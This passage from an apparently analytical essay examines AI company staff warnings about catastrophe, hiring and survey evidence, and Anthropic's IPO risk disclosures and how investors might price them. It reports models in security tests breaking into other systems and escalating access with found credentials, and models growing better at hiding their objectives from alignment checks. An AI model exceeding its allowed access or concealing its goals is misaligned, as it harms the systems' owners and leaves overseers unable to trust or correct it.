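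Pachocki doesn't mention the change in Astra's design that The Information had reported five days earlier, which reportedly made the model's reasoning harder to see. The omission could mean that the report was wrong, that the change mattered little or that OpenAI considered it a trade secret. But it illustrates an advantage executives have over their staff. A chief scientist can publish a worrying conclusion and leave out a design detail with the company's approval, while an employee who thinks the detail is the important part may have no safe way to say so.

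### Do executives sound milder in public?

Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. He named nobody and quoted no conversation, so the claim is hard to test directly. The ideal evidence would be a private message and a public statement by the same person, in the same month, about the probability of the same event, but no such pair has become public.

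Some of the indirect evidence supports him. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) describes other employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI warning of the danger after his post. Zvi Mowshowitz called this a preference cascade, in which people reveal a belief once they see that others share it. If that is right, some of these employees had been more worried than they had said.

Amodei himself has made a similar charge. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* quotes him in its headline about AI risks as saying "For too long the industry lied." He was accusing the industry and not Anthropic in particular, but it is unusual for a chief executive to accuse his own industry of lying.

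Pachocki writes in an essay that early results in mid-2023 convinced two OpenAI researchers that they would see machines meaningfully smarter than people in their lifetime, and that they spent that night at the office wondering "how to alert people to the significance of this". OpenAI didn't release its first reasoning model until September 2024. The company had said publicly in 2023 that superintelligence might come within the decade, but it had kept back some of the best evidence for this.

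Emails from Musk's dispute with OpenAI show a similar gap over openness. In January 2016, Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk and others that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that sharing its science helped with recruitment in the meantime. OpenAI's public image then was of a lab that shared its work. The email shows that its leaders could privately hold a strategy at odds with that image, but not that they were hiding how dangerous they thought AI was.

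There is also good evidence that they didn't hide it. Altman wrote on his blog in 2015, before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, argues that AI company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. Newton (2026), in *The AI safety vibe shift*, similarly says that Hubinger had posted such warnings for years. In a 2022 talk, Hubinger guessed that a model that thought it could kill people "just murders us". Newton's fiancé works at Anthropic, but the talk is public, so readers can check the quotation.

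Alexander also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, in which more than half put the chance of human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment at 10% or more. Most respondents were academics with no company to protect. Executives who privately shared this fear would have held a fairly common view in their field.

An October Axios story shows that AI executives kept their political preparations private, but it is weaker evidence that they hid the danger than it looks. *The Clause That Can’t Fire* (Herbst, 2026) relays the story, which said that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were "privately gaming out scenarios" for a public revolt after an AI catastrophe. They expected a cyberattack that might cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. OpenAI answered that its exercises covered a range of scenarios and treated none as inevitable,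 and Anthropic declined to comment. Amodei had publicly described a takeover of the internet a month earlier.

Fortune (2026) reported in August that Amodei had toned down his warning that AI could wipe out half of white-collar jobs, and that Altman had changed his message in a similar way, as their companies prepared to sell shares. But Amodei published his strongest warning of catastrophe the next month, which suggests that the share sale was not the reason he softened his warning about jobs.

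In an earlier interview reported by The Decoder, Amodei described the arguments of "doomers" as "gobbledegook". He was talking about people who claim they can logically prove that AI can't be made safe. Neither Coxon nor Hubinger had claimed that, so the remark doesn't contradict his agreement with Coxon.

A person can also sound calm or frightened while describing a single belief. Amodei has given a 25% chance that things go really badly, and has also said that the right choices can make the risks very small. Suppose he thinks the chance of disaster is 1% if people make the right choices and 50% if they don't, and that they are about equally likely to do either. Then:

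*0.51 × 1% + 0.49 × 50% ≈ 25%*

The 1% and 50% are invented, but they show how he could truthfully tell an interviewer that the risk can be tiny and tell a colleague that it is one in four. An audience that heard only the first statement would be badly misled about how worried he is.

Coxon is probably right that many executives choose milder words for the press. In the opening of his September essay, for example, Amodei wrote of "losing control of AI systems", where Hubinger had written that AI could "kill all humans". But readers could have found out years ago whether these executives feared a catastrophe.

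### Accuracy, panic and liability

Companies have a reasonable interest in accuracy. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, argues that some of Coxon's claims were true, some were speculative, and some were outside his expertise. Marcus thinks the media seldom make these distinctions. Companies would improve public debate by asking employees to separate what they have measured from what they expect, but asking them to leave out their expectations would hide something the public has a reason to know.

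Alarming people who can do nothing about a danger may also be harmful. Forlini (2026) wrote that posts such as Coxon's leave the public anxious and unsure what to do. But silence can cause panic too. On 30 November a rumour spread that unreleased AI research had broken RSA, the encryption that protects much of online banking. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, recounts that governments issued statements and people online told one another to fill water jugs and print their documents. The encryption turned out to be unbroken. Anthropic could have issued a short denial that morning and revealed very little, but it said nothing until it published the research that evening.

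Parekh was responding to an essay in which the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argued that AI companies profit from such scares. Anthropic may simply have been keeping to its publication schedule, but people who already distrust it had no reason to assume so. Amodei had written in August that the public's negative view of AI was "fundamentally a crisis of trust".

Liability is a stronger reason for a company to be careful, though not necessarily a good one for the public. If a model caused a disaster, the victims' lawyers would quote Hubinger's post about the missing plan. Deleting the post or forbidding the next one would not remove the problem, because a court could order the company to hand over internal messages with the same content. The company would then also have to explain why it had told only its own staff.

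## Do warnings help or hurt hiring?

Public warnings of catastrophe probably affect who joins a frontier AI company more than how many people join. In 2024, OpenAI lost nearly half of the staff who focused on long-term risks, yet by July 2026 more than 10,000 people on LinkedIn listed it as their employer. Anthropic's leaders often talk about catastrophe, and some applicants pay thousands of dollars for coaching to get a job there. But both companies also pay extremely well, so it is hard to tell whether the warnings helped hiring, hurt it or had no effect.

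### Two opposite effects

A warning can attract people who share the fear. A researcher who thinks somebody will build superintelligence anyway may want to work for the company that seems most likely to do it carefully. Anthropic began with such people. Seven people left OpenAI to found it in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders were not taking safety seriously enough, according to former employees quoted in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026). Most of its early employees came from the AI safety community, and it had a safety team before it had a product.

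The same fear can lead people to avoid joining a company or to leave it. Someone who believes a company might help kill everyone has a good reason to work elsewhere, even if its competitors are worse. Coxon left Anthropic for roughly this reason.

Others work on the danger from outside the companies. In the summer of 2026 the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman received a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, and immediately announced that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety. *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026) reports that by early September he was setting up the Mathematical AI Safety Institute. His two reasons were fear of extinction and his belief that the kind of mathematics he enjoyed had little future, presumably because AI had become so good at it.

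A warning's effects on worried candidates and on everyone else can nearly cancel out. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company offers jobs to 1,000 people, 100 of whom worry about catastrophe. If a public warning from its chief executive raises the acceptance rate from 20% to 40% among the worried candidates and lowers it from 30% to 28% among the others, total hires rise from 290 to 292.

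| Candidates | Offers | Accept without the warning | Accept with the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried about catastrophe | 100 | 20 | 40 |
| Not worried | 900 | 270 | 252 |
| Total | 1,000 | 290 | 292 |

The company hires almost exactly as many people with the warning as without it, but the warning doubles the proportion of hires who worry about catastrophe, from 7% to 14%.

A warning from someone who is resigning may instead hurt the company's hiring, because worried candidates learn from it that the company is less careful than they thought. It can also help a competitor. Leike, a senior researcher, criticised OpenAI and joined Anthropic, so the industry as a whole did not lose him.

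### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts asked AI researchers nearly identical questions in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The last of these surveys, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), had 2,778 respondents. One question asked how likely it was that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to Kauk (2026), 1,321 researchers answered it. Kauk put the same question to 241 AI models in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*.

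Half of the researchers gave a probability of 5% or more. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects that framing the question this way promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat. Between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on how the question was worded.

Many of the worried researchers were also optimists. In the 2023 survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, and 48% of those optimists still gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. About a third of all respondents (0.68 × 0.48) held both views. Someone with both views could reasonably take a job at a frontier company and still worry about it.

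A team at University College London got a different result when it asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that existential risk was not their main worry. The two results are compatible, since someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% may worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. The open question may be the better guide to hiring, because a danger that people mention only when a survey asks about it is unlikely to decide where they work.

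*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which over half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. People can hold this policy view and still work at a frontier company. Amodei, who runs one, also wants to slow down.

### Surveys of people who work in AI

Movchan Agency, a commercial firm, surveyed AI workers about their own employers. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 82% had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky, and 54% had done so more than once. When asked why, 42% said they feared that the industry would blacklist them, and 40% said they feared losing equity. If the 42% refers only to people who had kept quiet, about 34% of all respondents had done so for fear of blacklisting.

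The survey probably overstates how often AI workers stay silent about catastrophic risks. Its question covered concerns about a product's capability or accuracy as well as its safety, so an engineer who didn't mention that a chatbot gets dates wrong would count as staying silent. The results also depend on whom the agency counted as an AI worker, since a company that adds a chatbot to its website is very different from OpenAI.

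Many of Movchan's respondents said they would leave for a company with a more honest public position. This is the closest available evidence on how warnings affect people's willingness to work at a company, but a more honest position could mean more warnings or fewer. Nearly a quarter thought their company exaggerated what its AI could do, and some of them might prefer an employer that made fewer dramatic claims, including claims that its technology could end the world.

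Only that answer is about choosing an employer, and none of these results is about whether respondents would hire someone who had given a public warning. AIWI has designed an anonymous survey for AI company insiders that could help with the hiring question. Participants don't have to name their employer, which should make them more candid, but a comparison between companies can't include those who leave it blank.

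In a better test, researchers would describe the same job, with the same pay, to two randomly assigned groups of engineers or students. One group would also read that the company's chief executive had warned of extinction, and both would say whether they would apply. Students would be especially useful because they have no equity to protect and have not yet decided whether to work for an AI company. The answers would still be hypothetical, and turning down a real offer of several hundred thousand dollars is much harder than saying in a survey that you wouldn't apply.

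### The July 2026 letter

*Pacing the Frontier* is better evidence of what frontier company staff believe, because most signatories gave their names and employers. The signatories warn of a real risk that AI development "rapidly accelerates beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They add that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development.

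The press gave different numbers of signatories mainly because the list kept growing. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 on 28 July, the day the letter came out. The letter's own website showed 1,171 the next day, Notebookcheck found 1,293 on the morning of 30 July, and Willison gave 1,324 on 2 August. The copy of the list made by akrolsmir on the first day gives the number from each of the four largest employers:

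| Employer | Signatories | Share of the list | A senior signatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% | Dario Amodei, chief executive |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% | Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist |
| Google, including DeepMind | 191 | 17% | Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer |
| Meta | 62 | 5% | Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist |
| Others | 18 | 2% | John Schulman, Thinking Machines' chief scientist |

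Senior people were more likely to sign than their colleagues. thezvi writes that far more than 4% of the biggest names signed, and that the organisers seem to have focused on senior staff. It is therefore unclear whether senior people worry more, as Marks claimed about Anthropic, or were more likely to be invited. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, organised the letter. Guidelight's co-founder Steven Adler is one of the safety researchers who left OpenAI in 2024 and then warned the public.

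People outside safety research also signed the letter, including an Anthropic recruiter, several people in sales, and Nicholas Joseph, the head of pre-training at Anthropic, whose team makes the company's models more capable. Joseph wrote that the models were doing more of this work every month and that a rapid acceleration might be dangerous for society.

A signature is weak evidence of how frightened someone is. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that many signatories he had spoken to did not want a pause. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on existential risk, complained that the phrase "emerging risks" could mean anything from today's security failures to machines replacing humanity. He compared the letter to engineers who know a bridge may well collapse but begin by praising the better commutes it could create.

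The optional comments are more informative. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic wrote that the pace of development was not yet dangerous but that the world should have the option to slow down. David Clyde, who works on pre-training at OpenAI, was "quite afraid" of every path without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Swante Scholz of Google worried that the company was contributing to a race that made catastrophe much more likely.

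Fear doesn't stop everyone from working at a frontier company, and it may be one of the reasons some people stay. But the letter can't show how many people fear keeps away. Anyone who had turned down a job at OpenAI because of the danger, or had already resigned over it, couldn't sign as an employee. Coxon signed the letter while he still worked at Anthropic and resigned six weeks later.

The list also includes a Daniel M. Ziegler at Anthropic, apparently the former OpenAI engineer who helped organise the "Right to Warn" letter. As with Leike, criticising one frontier company does not seem to have stopped him from working for another.

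### Who stays and who moves

SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers through online profiles, reported in May 2025 that 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. It also found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. These figures are estimates from incomplete public data, and they predate the events of 2026.

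The figures are weak evidence that a reputation for caution helps a company keep its staff. Google DeepMind retained people almost as well as Anthropic, though safety was a much smaller part of its appeal to recruits. Anthropic's value was also rising quickly, so anyone who resigned early gave up unvested equity that might soon be worth much more. The ratio of eight to one is hard to interpret because OpenAI was the larger company. If the ratio is based on numbers of people rather than rates, and OpenAI had twice as many engineers, the difference per engineer would be four to one.

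OpenAI's departures in 2024 were concentrated among the people most worried about catastrophe. About 14 people left its long-term risk work, few compared with the 10,473 who listed OpenAI as their employer in July 2026, and the company kept growing. But a researcher who has spent years studying how to control superintelligence is much harder to replace than a salesperson.

The public warnings may not have caused those departures. OpenAI's safety staff had all lived through the failed attempt to remove Altman and seen how the company treated their work, so a quieter colleague could have left for the same reasons as Leike without ever reading his posts. A warning would matter more if it changed the mind of someone who had been planning to stay, but a list of departures doesn't identify such people.

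### Anthropic's worry about money

Anthropic now has a different recruiting problem, because jobs there once appealed mainly to people worried about AI but can now also make employees rich. Amodei has reportedly expressed concern about keeping employees genuinely committed to the company's mission, according to *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026). Interviewers reportedly ask candidates how they would feel if Anthropic gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero.

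One candidate wrote on Blind, an anonymous workplace site, that they had honestly answered no, they would not be happy. But a less honest candidate can simply say yes, which weakens the question. Fore reports that some applicants spend more than $4,000 on private coaching, and a coach could easily teach them what to say.

Suppose that 30 out of 100 applicants care mainly about the mission and all of them give the answer Anthropic wants. If one in five of the other 70 also gives it, 44 people pass, and 68% of them are sincere. If coaching persuades four in five of the others to give that answer, 86 people pass and only 35% are sincere:

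*30 ÷ (30 + 0.8 × 70) ≈ 35%*

Anthropic would then learn almost nothing from the question, since 30% of the applicants were sincere to begin with. These numbers are also invented. A lower salary would be a more reliable test, because insincere candidates would have to give up money, but Anthropic would lose many good engineers to its competitors.

People who joined Anthropic in 2021 took a bigger financial risk than people who join now, because the company had no product and nobody could be confident that its shares would be worth much. That risk helped screen out applicants who mainly wanted money, without interviewers having to ask about their motives. The company's commercial success has weakened this filter.

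### Divisions inside and around Anthropic

In a November 2026 account of Anthropic's culture, Nolan reported that the company had at times struggled to stay focused on safety as it grew, citing three former employees and two other people familiar with the company. Five people are too few to represent a workforce of more than 5,000, and former employees may be more critical than those who stayed. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company remained true to its vision and wanted AI companies to compete on safety.

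Growth alone would have changed the culture. If 80 of Anthropic's first 100 employees came from the safety community, the company would need 4,000 such people to keep the same proportion in a staff of 5,000. In a comment on the July letter, a Meta employee estimated that fewer than 10,000 people worldwide work full time on reducing AI's risks. On those rough numbers, Anthropic would have to employ at least two-fifths of them.

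Some of the people who might once have joined Anthropic now oppose it. On Anthropic's first day as a public company, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement, and Coxon spoke to them. Adler told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". They presumably think the company leading the race is the most likely to build a superintelligence it can't control, however careful it is.

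The protest is the clearest sign that Anthropic's warnings can work against it. The company told people that advanced AI might be catastrophic, and some who agreed concluded that Anthropic should stop building it. But the protest is weak evidence of a recruiting problem, because the protesters may never have wanted to work there. Anthropic would have more reason to worry if safety researchers began turning down its offers, or if its own safety staff left for non-profits. OpenAI may have a different problem after the dismissals of October 2026, because safety researchers might now worry more about losing their jobs than about what AI could do to the world.

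### Pay and success hide the effect

In August 2026 Anthropic advertised base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000, plus equity, for experienced software engineers. It had more than 500 open jobs, including about 90 in sales, more than 60 in AI research and engineering, and 47 in security. A salesperson may care much less about misalignment than a safety researcher, so a warning could have a large effect on applications from a small group, such as safety researchers, and hardly any effect on the total.

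Success attracts people for other reasons as well. Researchers want to work with the best models and plenty of computing power, and a few years at a famous company will help them get their next job. Suppose that higher pay and better products would have doubled the number of applications, but a warning discouraged one in ten of those people:

*2 × 0.9 = 1.8*

Applications would still rise by 80%, so the company could easily conclude that the warning had done no harm. A company could also make the opposite mistake and blame a researcher's protest resignation for later departures, when staff left because a competitor had just raised its pay.

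The companies could estimate the effect from records they already have. When Coxon posted his resignation in early September 2026, some people must have had unanswered job offers from Anthropic. Anthropic could compare their acceptance rate with the rate in the weeks before, when the pay and the expected share sale were much the same. It could also check whether safety researchers reacted differently from salespeople.

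Even those records might miss a modest effect. If Anthropic made 100 offers in each period and about 80% of people normally accepted, the acceptance rate would have to change by roughly 16 percentage points for the company to have an 80% chance of detecting it:

*2.8 × √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.16*

It is harder to test whether employers hold a warning against an applicant. Economists often study discrimination by sending employers invented CVs that differ in one detail, but that would hardly work for senior AI researchers, whose work and reputations are easy to check. Researchers could instead show hiring managers descriptions of imaginary candidates, some of whom had publicly criticised a former employer. But managers might be reluctant to admit they would reject the critics, especially at a company whose chief executive has warned of catastrophe.

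## How do investors respond?

Investors bought about $81 billion of Anthropic's shares in November 2026, less than a month after the company told them in writing that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It was the largest initial public offering (IPO) on record, so the warning did not keep investors away. Nobody appears to have measured whether it changed the price they were willing to pay, and the usual methods work badly for a company that was private when its staff spoke out.

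### What a risk factor is for

Before selling shares to the American public, a company must file an S-1 with the SEC that includes risk factors. In *AI: Should Risk Factors Warn of Terminator's 'Judgment Day'?* (2026), Meredith Ervine writes that risk factors are meant to describe what makes an investment risky and to protect the company against lawsuits.

If the share price falls after an IPO, buyers can sue over anything important that the S-1 got wrong or left out, without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them. The directors, the executives who signed the S-1 and the banks that sold the shares are also liable, unless they can show they checked the facts with reasonable care. A specific warning is a good defence, because it is hard for investors to argue that the company hid a danger it had described to them.

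Executives normally break no rule by not mentioning extinction risk on a podcast, and an investor who sued over something they did say would generally have to prove deliberate or reckless deceit. Executives can therefore tailor what they say in interviews to the audience. Lawyers, however, review every sentence of an S-1 and worry more about omitting a danger than about including one, so the inclusion of a risk factor doesn't show that the company thinks the danger is likely.

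Risk factors are more informative about things that have already happened. American courts have let investors sue companies for describing something as a possibility when it had already occurred, as in a case about Facebook and the misuse of its users' data. Anthropic therefore had a strong reason to disclose what its models had already done. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the company told investors four of its models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. One model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials, changed settings and got into someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks.

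### The passage about humanity

In a sentence that made headlines, quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), Anthropic wrote that concerns "have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers", as well as by regulators and others, that sufficiently advanced AI could pose catastrophic or existential risks. It said this could happen if people developed and ran such systems without appropriate safeguards, particularly if they misused them or gave them a high degree of autonomy.

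Anthropic reports a concern in this sentence without saying that it shares it. It gives no probability and doesn't identify the worried people inside the company. One of them is the chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has put his own p(doom) at between 10% and 25% (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). An investor who read only the S-1's sentence might assume that the worried people were less senior.

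Anthropic may have included the words "within our organization" because employees had spoken publicly. By October, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks had both posted that people at Anthropic believed AI could cause human extinction, so a filing that attributed the worry only to outsiders would have been easy to contradict. But the phrase could already have been in the confidential draft that Anthropic submitted on 1 June, three months before Jacob Coxon resigned. Researchers should be able to check, because the SEC requires companies to publish their confidential drafts before they market the shares. If the phrase first appeared after September, it would be one of the few traceable effects of a staff warning on what a company told the public.

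Nolan reports that Anthropic's models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including its safety research. The company warned that a misaligned model could undermine that work or introduce weaknesses into the training of later models. It also said that models had become better at concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". An AI catastrophe might cause more damage than the whole insurance industry could pay for.

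Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, quotes a warning that a serious incident at any frontier company could damage the industry's reputation and lead governments to impose sweeping rules. This could hurt Anthropic even if its own models did no harm, so investors can't avoid the risk by choosing the most careful company.

### The warnings as a business risk

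Anthropic also told investors that its warnings might cost them money, writing in its IPO filing that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation" (quoted in Chakravorti, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*).

Nolan's headline mentions both Amodei's reputation and the end of humanity. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, quotes Anthropic's admission that "statements by our executives" have attracted criticism from influential politicians. Anthropic was already in several disputes with the federal government, but said it expected to keep speaking out on AI policy.

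Companies sometimes warn investors about their leaders' public statements. SpaceX, which owns xAI, told its investors that Elon Musk's statements could help or hurt the business. Anthropic's disclosure comes closest to a frontier company publicly acknowledging that its warnings about AI risk harm the company, but it doesn't estimate how much.

Investors who wish Amodei would say less can sell their shares, but they have little power over him. According to the cover pages of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and an independent trust chooses a majority of the directors. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so the law requires it to balance its shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) predicted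 that this duty might lead some investors to value the shares less.

### Did Anthropic play the danger down?

Mills called these the wildest risk factors in the history of IPOs. Mowshowitz (2026), by contrast, objected in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treated most alignment problems as ordinary ones. He thought the company wanted credit for a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal business.

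They were comparing the filing with different things. It is extraordinary compared with other companies' filings but mild compared with what Anthropic's own staff had written a few weeks earlier. An investor would presumably want to know, for example, that Hubinger thought the company had no plan for controlling superintelligence.

The lawyers had reason to use the passive voice, since anyone who later sued Anthropic over an accident could quote a blunter sentence in court. The State of AI, a website that covers the industry, had argued in September that discussing existential risk had done Anthropic unusually little harm and had helped set it apart from its competitors. Once the subject carried legal liability, the company chose weaker words. The weaker wording doesn't show that Amodei was insincere in his interviews, since a sincere person would also take a lawyer's advice.

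Mowshowitz also noticed a tension between Anthropic's business plan and its chief executive's policy proposals. Anthropic told investors that its plan depends on "closing the loop", which he takes to mean recursive self-improvement, and that the company will otherwise lose to its rivals. A month later, Amodei, the chief executive, proposed legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. The two positions are compatible if the limits bind every company equally, but investors were still investing in a plan that Amodei wanted the law to slow down.

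### Length, and what other companies wrote

The risk factors run to 69,800 words, about 30% of the filing. Mills compares this with 50,400 words from Quantinuum, a quantum computer maker, and 15,600 from Meta, which went public as Facebook in 2012. Ortutay counts 93 pages of risk factors out of 335, while SpaceX had 38 out of more than 250.

The length of a company's risk section is a poor measure of fear about its technology. Much of Anthropic's section covers ordinary business problems, such as keeping key staff, relying on a few large customers and paying for about $750 billion of computing commitments. Quantinuum's section is nearly three-quarters as long, though very few people expect quantum computers to be deadly. Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies IPOs, told CBS News that companies commonly list a wide range of risks when they go public.

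The wording is more unusual than the length. In February 2026, Ervine searched earlier filings and found companies warning that their AI products might harm their reputations if people objected to the effects on human rights, privacy or employment. She wondered, half jokingly, how an AI company would phrase the possibility of destroying humanity. OpenAI would be the most useful comparison, but it is still private and doesn't appear to have published an S-1.

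Chakravorti objects that even 69,800 words cover only the harm to shareholders. He says Anthropic mentions people's overreliance on AI once, in passing, and never mentions workers losing their skills. He wants the company to publish a second document about the harm to everyone else. An S-1 normally omits this, but the omission limits how much anyone can learn about catastrophe from investors' behaviour. Shareholders can lose no more than they invested, and other people could lose far more in a catastrophe.

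### The share sale

According to the Associated Press, Anthropic's base offering was 980 million shares at $83 each:

*980 million × $83 ≈ $81.3 billion*

Anthropic's shares rose 17% to about $97 on 19 November, their first day of trading, which valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion. The gain is weak evidence of investor confidence, because American IPOs have risen by a little under a fifth on average on their first day, partly because banks tend to set the offer price low enough to be sure of selling all the shares.

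Within a week, the shares fell below $83, more than 14% below the first day's closing price, Thomas Terrats reported in Fortune's *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (2026). By 4 December they were at around $120, about 45% above the offer price, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026).

People who bought at $83 had been able to read about the risks to humanity for more than three weeks. They might have paid $90 if nobody at Anthropic had ever mentioned extinction, or only $75. The company's value grew in the months when Coxon, Hubinger and Amodei gave their warnings. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) put it at $965 billion after the previous funding round. But revenue was also growing quickly, by 45% in the third quarter alone according to Mowshowitz, and this could easily have hidden a loss caused by the warnings.

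### How an event study works

An event study estimates how much a piece of news changed a company's value. A researcher identifies the day on which investors learned the news, then uses earlier trading, perhaps 120 days of it, to work out how the share usually moves with the market as a whole. This gives a prediction for the day of the news:

*predicted return = α + β × market return*

Here β describes how strongly the share follows the market, and α is its average drift when the market is flat. The difference between the prediction and what happened is the abnormal return:

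*abnormal return = actual return − predicted return*

An imaginary share has an α of zero and a β of 1.5. On the day an employee warns of extinction, the market falls by 1% and the share falls by 4%. The market accounts for 1.5 percentage points of the share's fall, so the abnormal return is −2.5%.

The price move may still have had nothing to do with the warning. If the share's abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 3%, a 2.5% move is ordinary. A single warning would have to move the price by about 8.4% (2.8 × 3%) for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. For a company worth $1.75 trillion, that is about $147 billion, so the study might well fail to detect a $100 billion loss caused by a warning.

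Averaging over four warnings would halve the smallest effect the study could reliably detect, to 4.2%, provided that no other important news came out on the same days. The AI industry had few days without important news in 2026.

### A company without a share price

Anthropic had no daily share price when Coxon resigned on 8 September, so nobody can calculate an abnormal return for his post. When Amodei's second essay on slowing AI development came out, the shares had been trading for little more than a week, which is far too short to estimate β.

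It would also be hard to say when investors learned about the warnings. In August, Gizmodo relayed a CNBC report that Anthropic's finance chief was taking questions from would-be investors and that the S-1 would describe public hostility to AI as a key risk. On 10 September, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) published a parody of the risk factors, including one about employees who would leave if the company stopped them scaring everyone. On 29 September, Reuters reported the S-1's actual passage about humanity, as quoted that day by the blogger Manton Reece (2026). Anthropic didn't publish the S-1 until 26 October, so an event study using that date might find no effect because investors already knew.

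Investors had other news to react to on both dates. On 29 September, Amodei was at the White House for a meeting with President Trump about AI. On 26 October, investors also received detailed figures on Anthropic's revenue, losses and computing commitments, which probably mattered more to most of them than the single sentence about humanity.

Prediction markets are one substitute for a share price. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a contract's price gives a rough probability. AllMind reports that on 6 September, two days before Coxon's post, Polymarket traders saw about a 60% chance that Anthropic would be worth at least $2 trillion on its first day of trading. A researcher could check whether that figure fell after the post. Mowshowitz did something similar with the company's third-quarter revenue, estimating from prediction markets that the news had lowered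 its value by about 4%.

The Polymarket contract is a crude measure, though, because it depends only on whether the value passes one threshold. Its price can fall because traders expect a lower value or because they expect a later listing in a worse market. Anthropic did miss the threshold on its first day, but traders had put the chance of a miss at 40% before Coxon said anything.

Researchers could also study listed companies that own part of Anthropic, such as Amazon and Google's parent, Alphabet, which have daily prices and years of trading history. But the effect of a warning on their share prices might be hard to detect. If a company worth $3 trillion held a $200 billion stake, and a warning cut the value of that stake by 10%, the company would lose $20 billion. That is about 0.7% of its own value, which is less than it might gain or lose on a normal day. Alphabet also owns Google DeepMind,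 so it might benefit from a warning that hurt only Anthropic.

Employees and early investors sometimes sell shares privately before a company goes public. These sales involve real money, but they can be months apart, and the parties don't have to publish the price. A change in price between a sale in August and another in October could reflect Coxon's resignation, Amodei's first essay or most of a quarter's growth.

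### Why share prices can't measure the fear of extinction

Even a perfect event study would reveal little about whether investors believed the most extreme warnings. An investor who expects extinction has no reason to prefer, say, a supermarket's shares to Anthropic's, because the choice makes no difference if everyone dies. That investor may, however, have a reason to stop saving and spend the money. Ervine makes a related point about the law, asking who could sue if AI caused human extinction.

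*AGI and the EMH* (2023), by the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish, argued that if investors expected AI to kill everyone soon, people would save less and long-term interest rates would rise. Rates at the time were too low to suggest that markets expected this. Interest rates also respond to inflation, government borrowing and much else, so they would be a poor measure of the effect of a single resignation.

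Share prices are more sensitive to disasters that people survive than to human extinction. An AI cyberattack could lead governments to shut down Anthropic's models, or could bankrupt the company through lawsuits, while most of the economy kept working. A warning could also lower the share price if investors expected it to lead to a legal limit on the speed of AI development, whether or not they believed the warning.

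A catastrophe bond could measure this kind of fear more directly. The buyer receives extra interest but loses the money if a specified disaster happens. Ervine mentions that the financial columnist Matt Levine has written about such bonds for AI. If an AI catastrophe bond paid six percentage points a year more than a safe bond, and would lose its entire value in the disaster, investors would probably be putting the yearly chance of that disaster at no more than about 6%, because some of the extra interest would compensate them for taking any risk at all. A jump in the extra interest after a warning would be good evidence that investors had taken the warning seriously. The method can't work for extinction, because nobody would be left to collect the money.

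### What investors say they worry about

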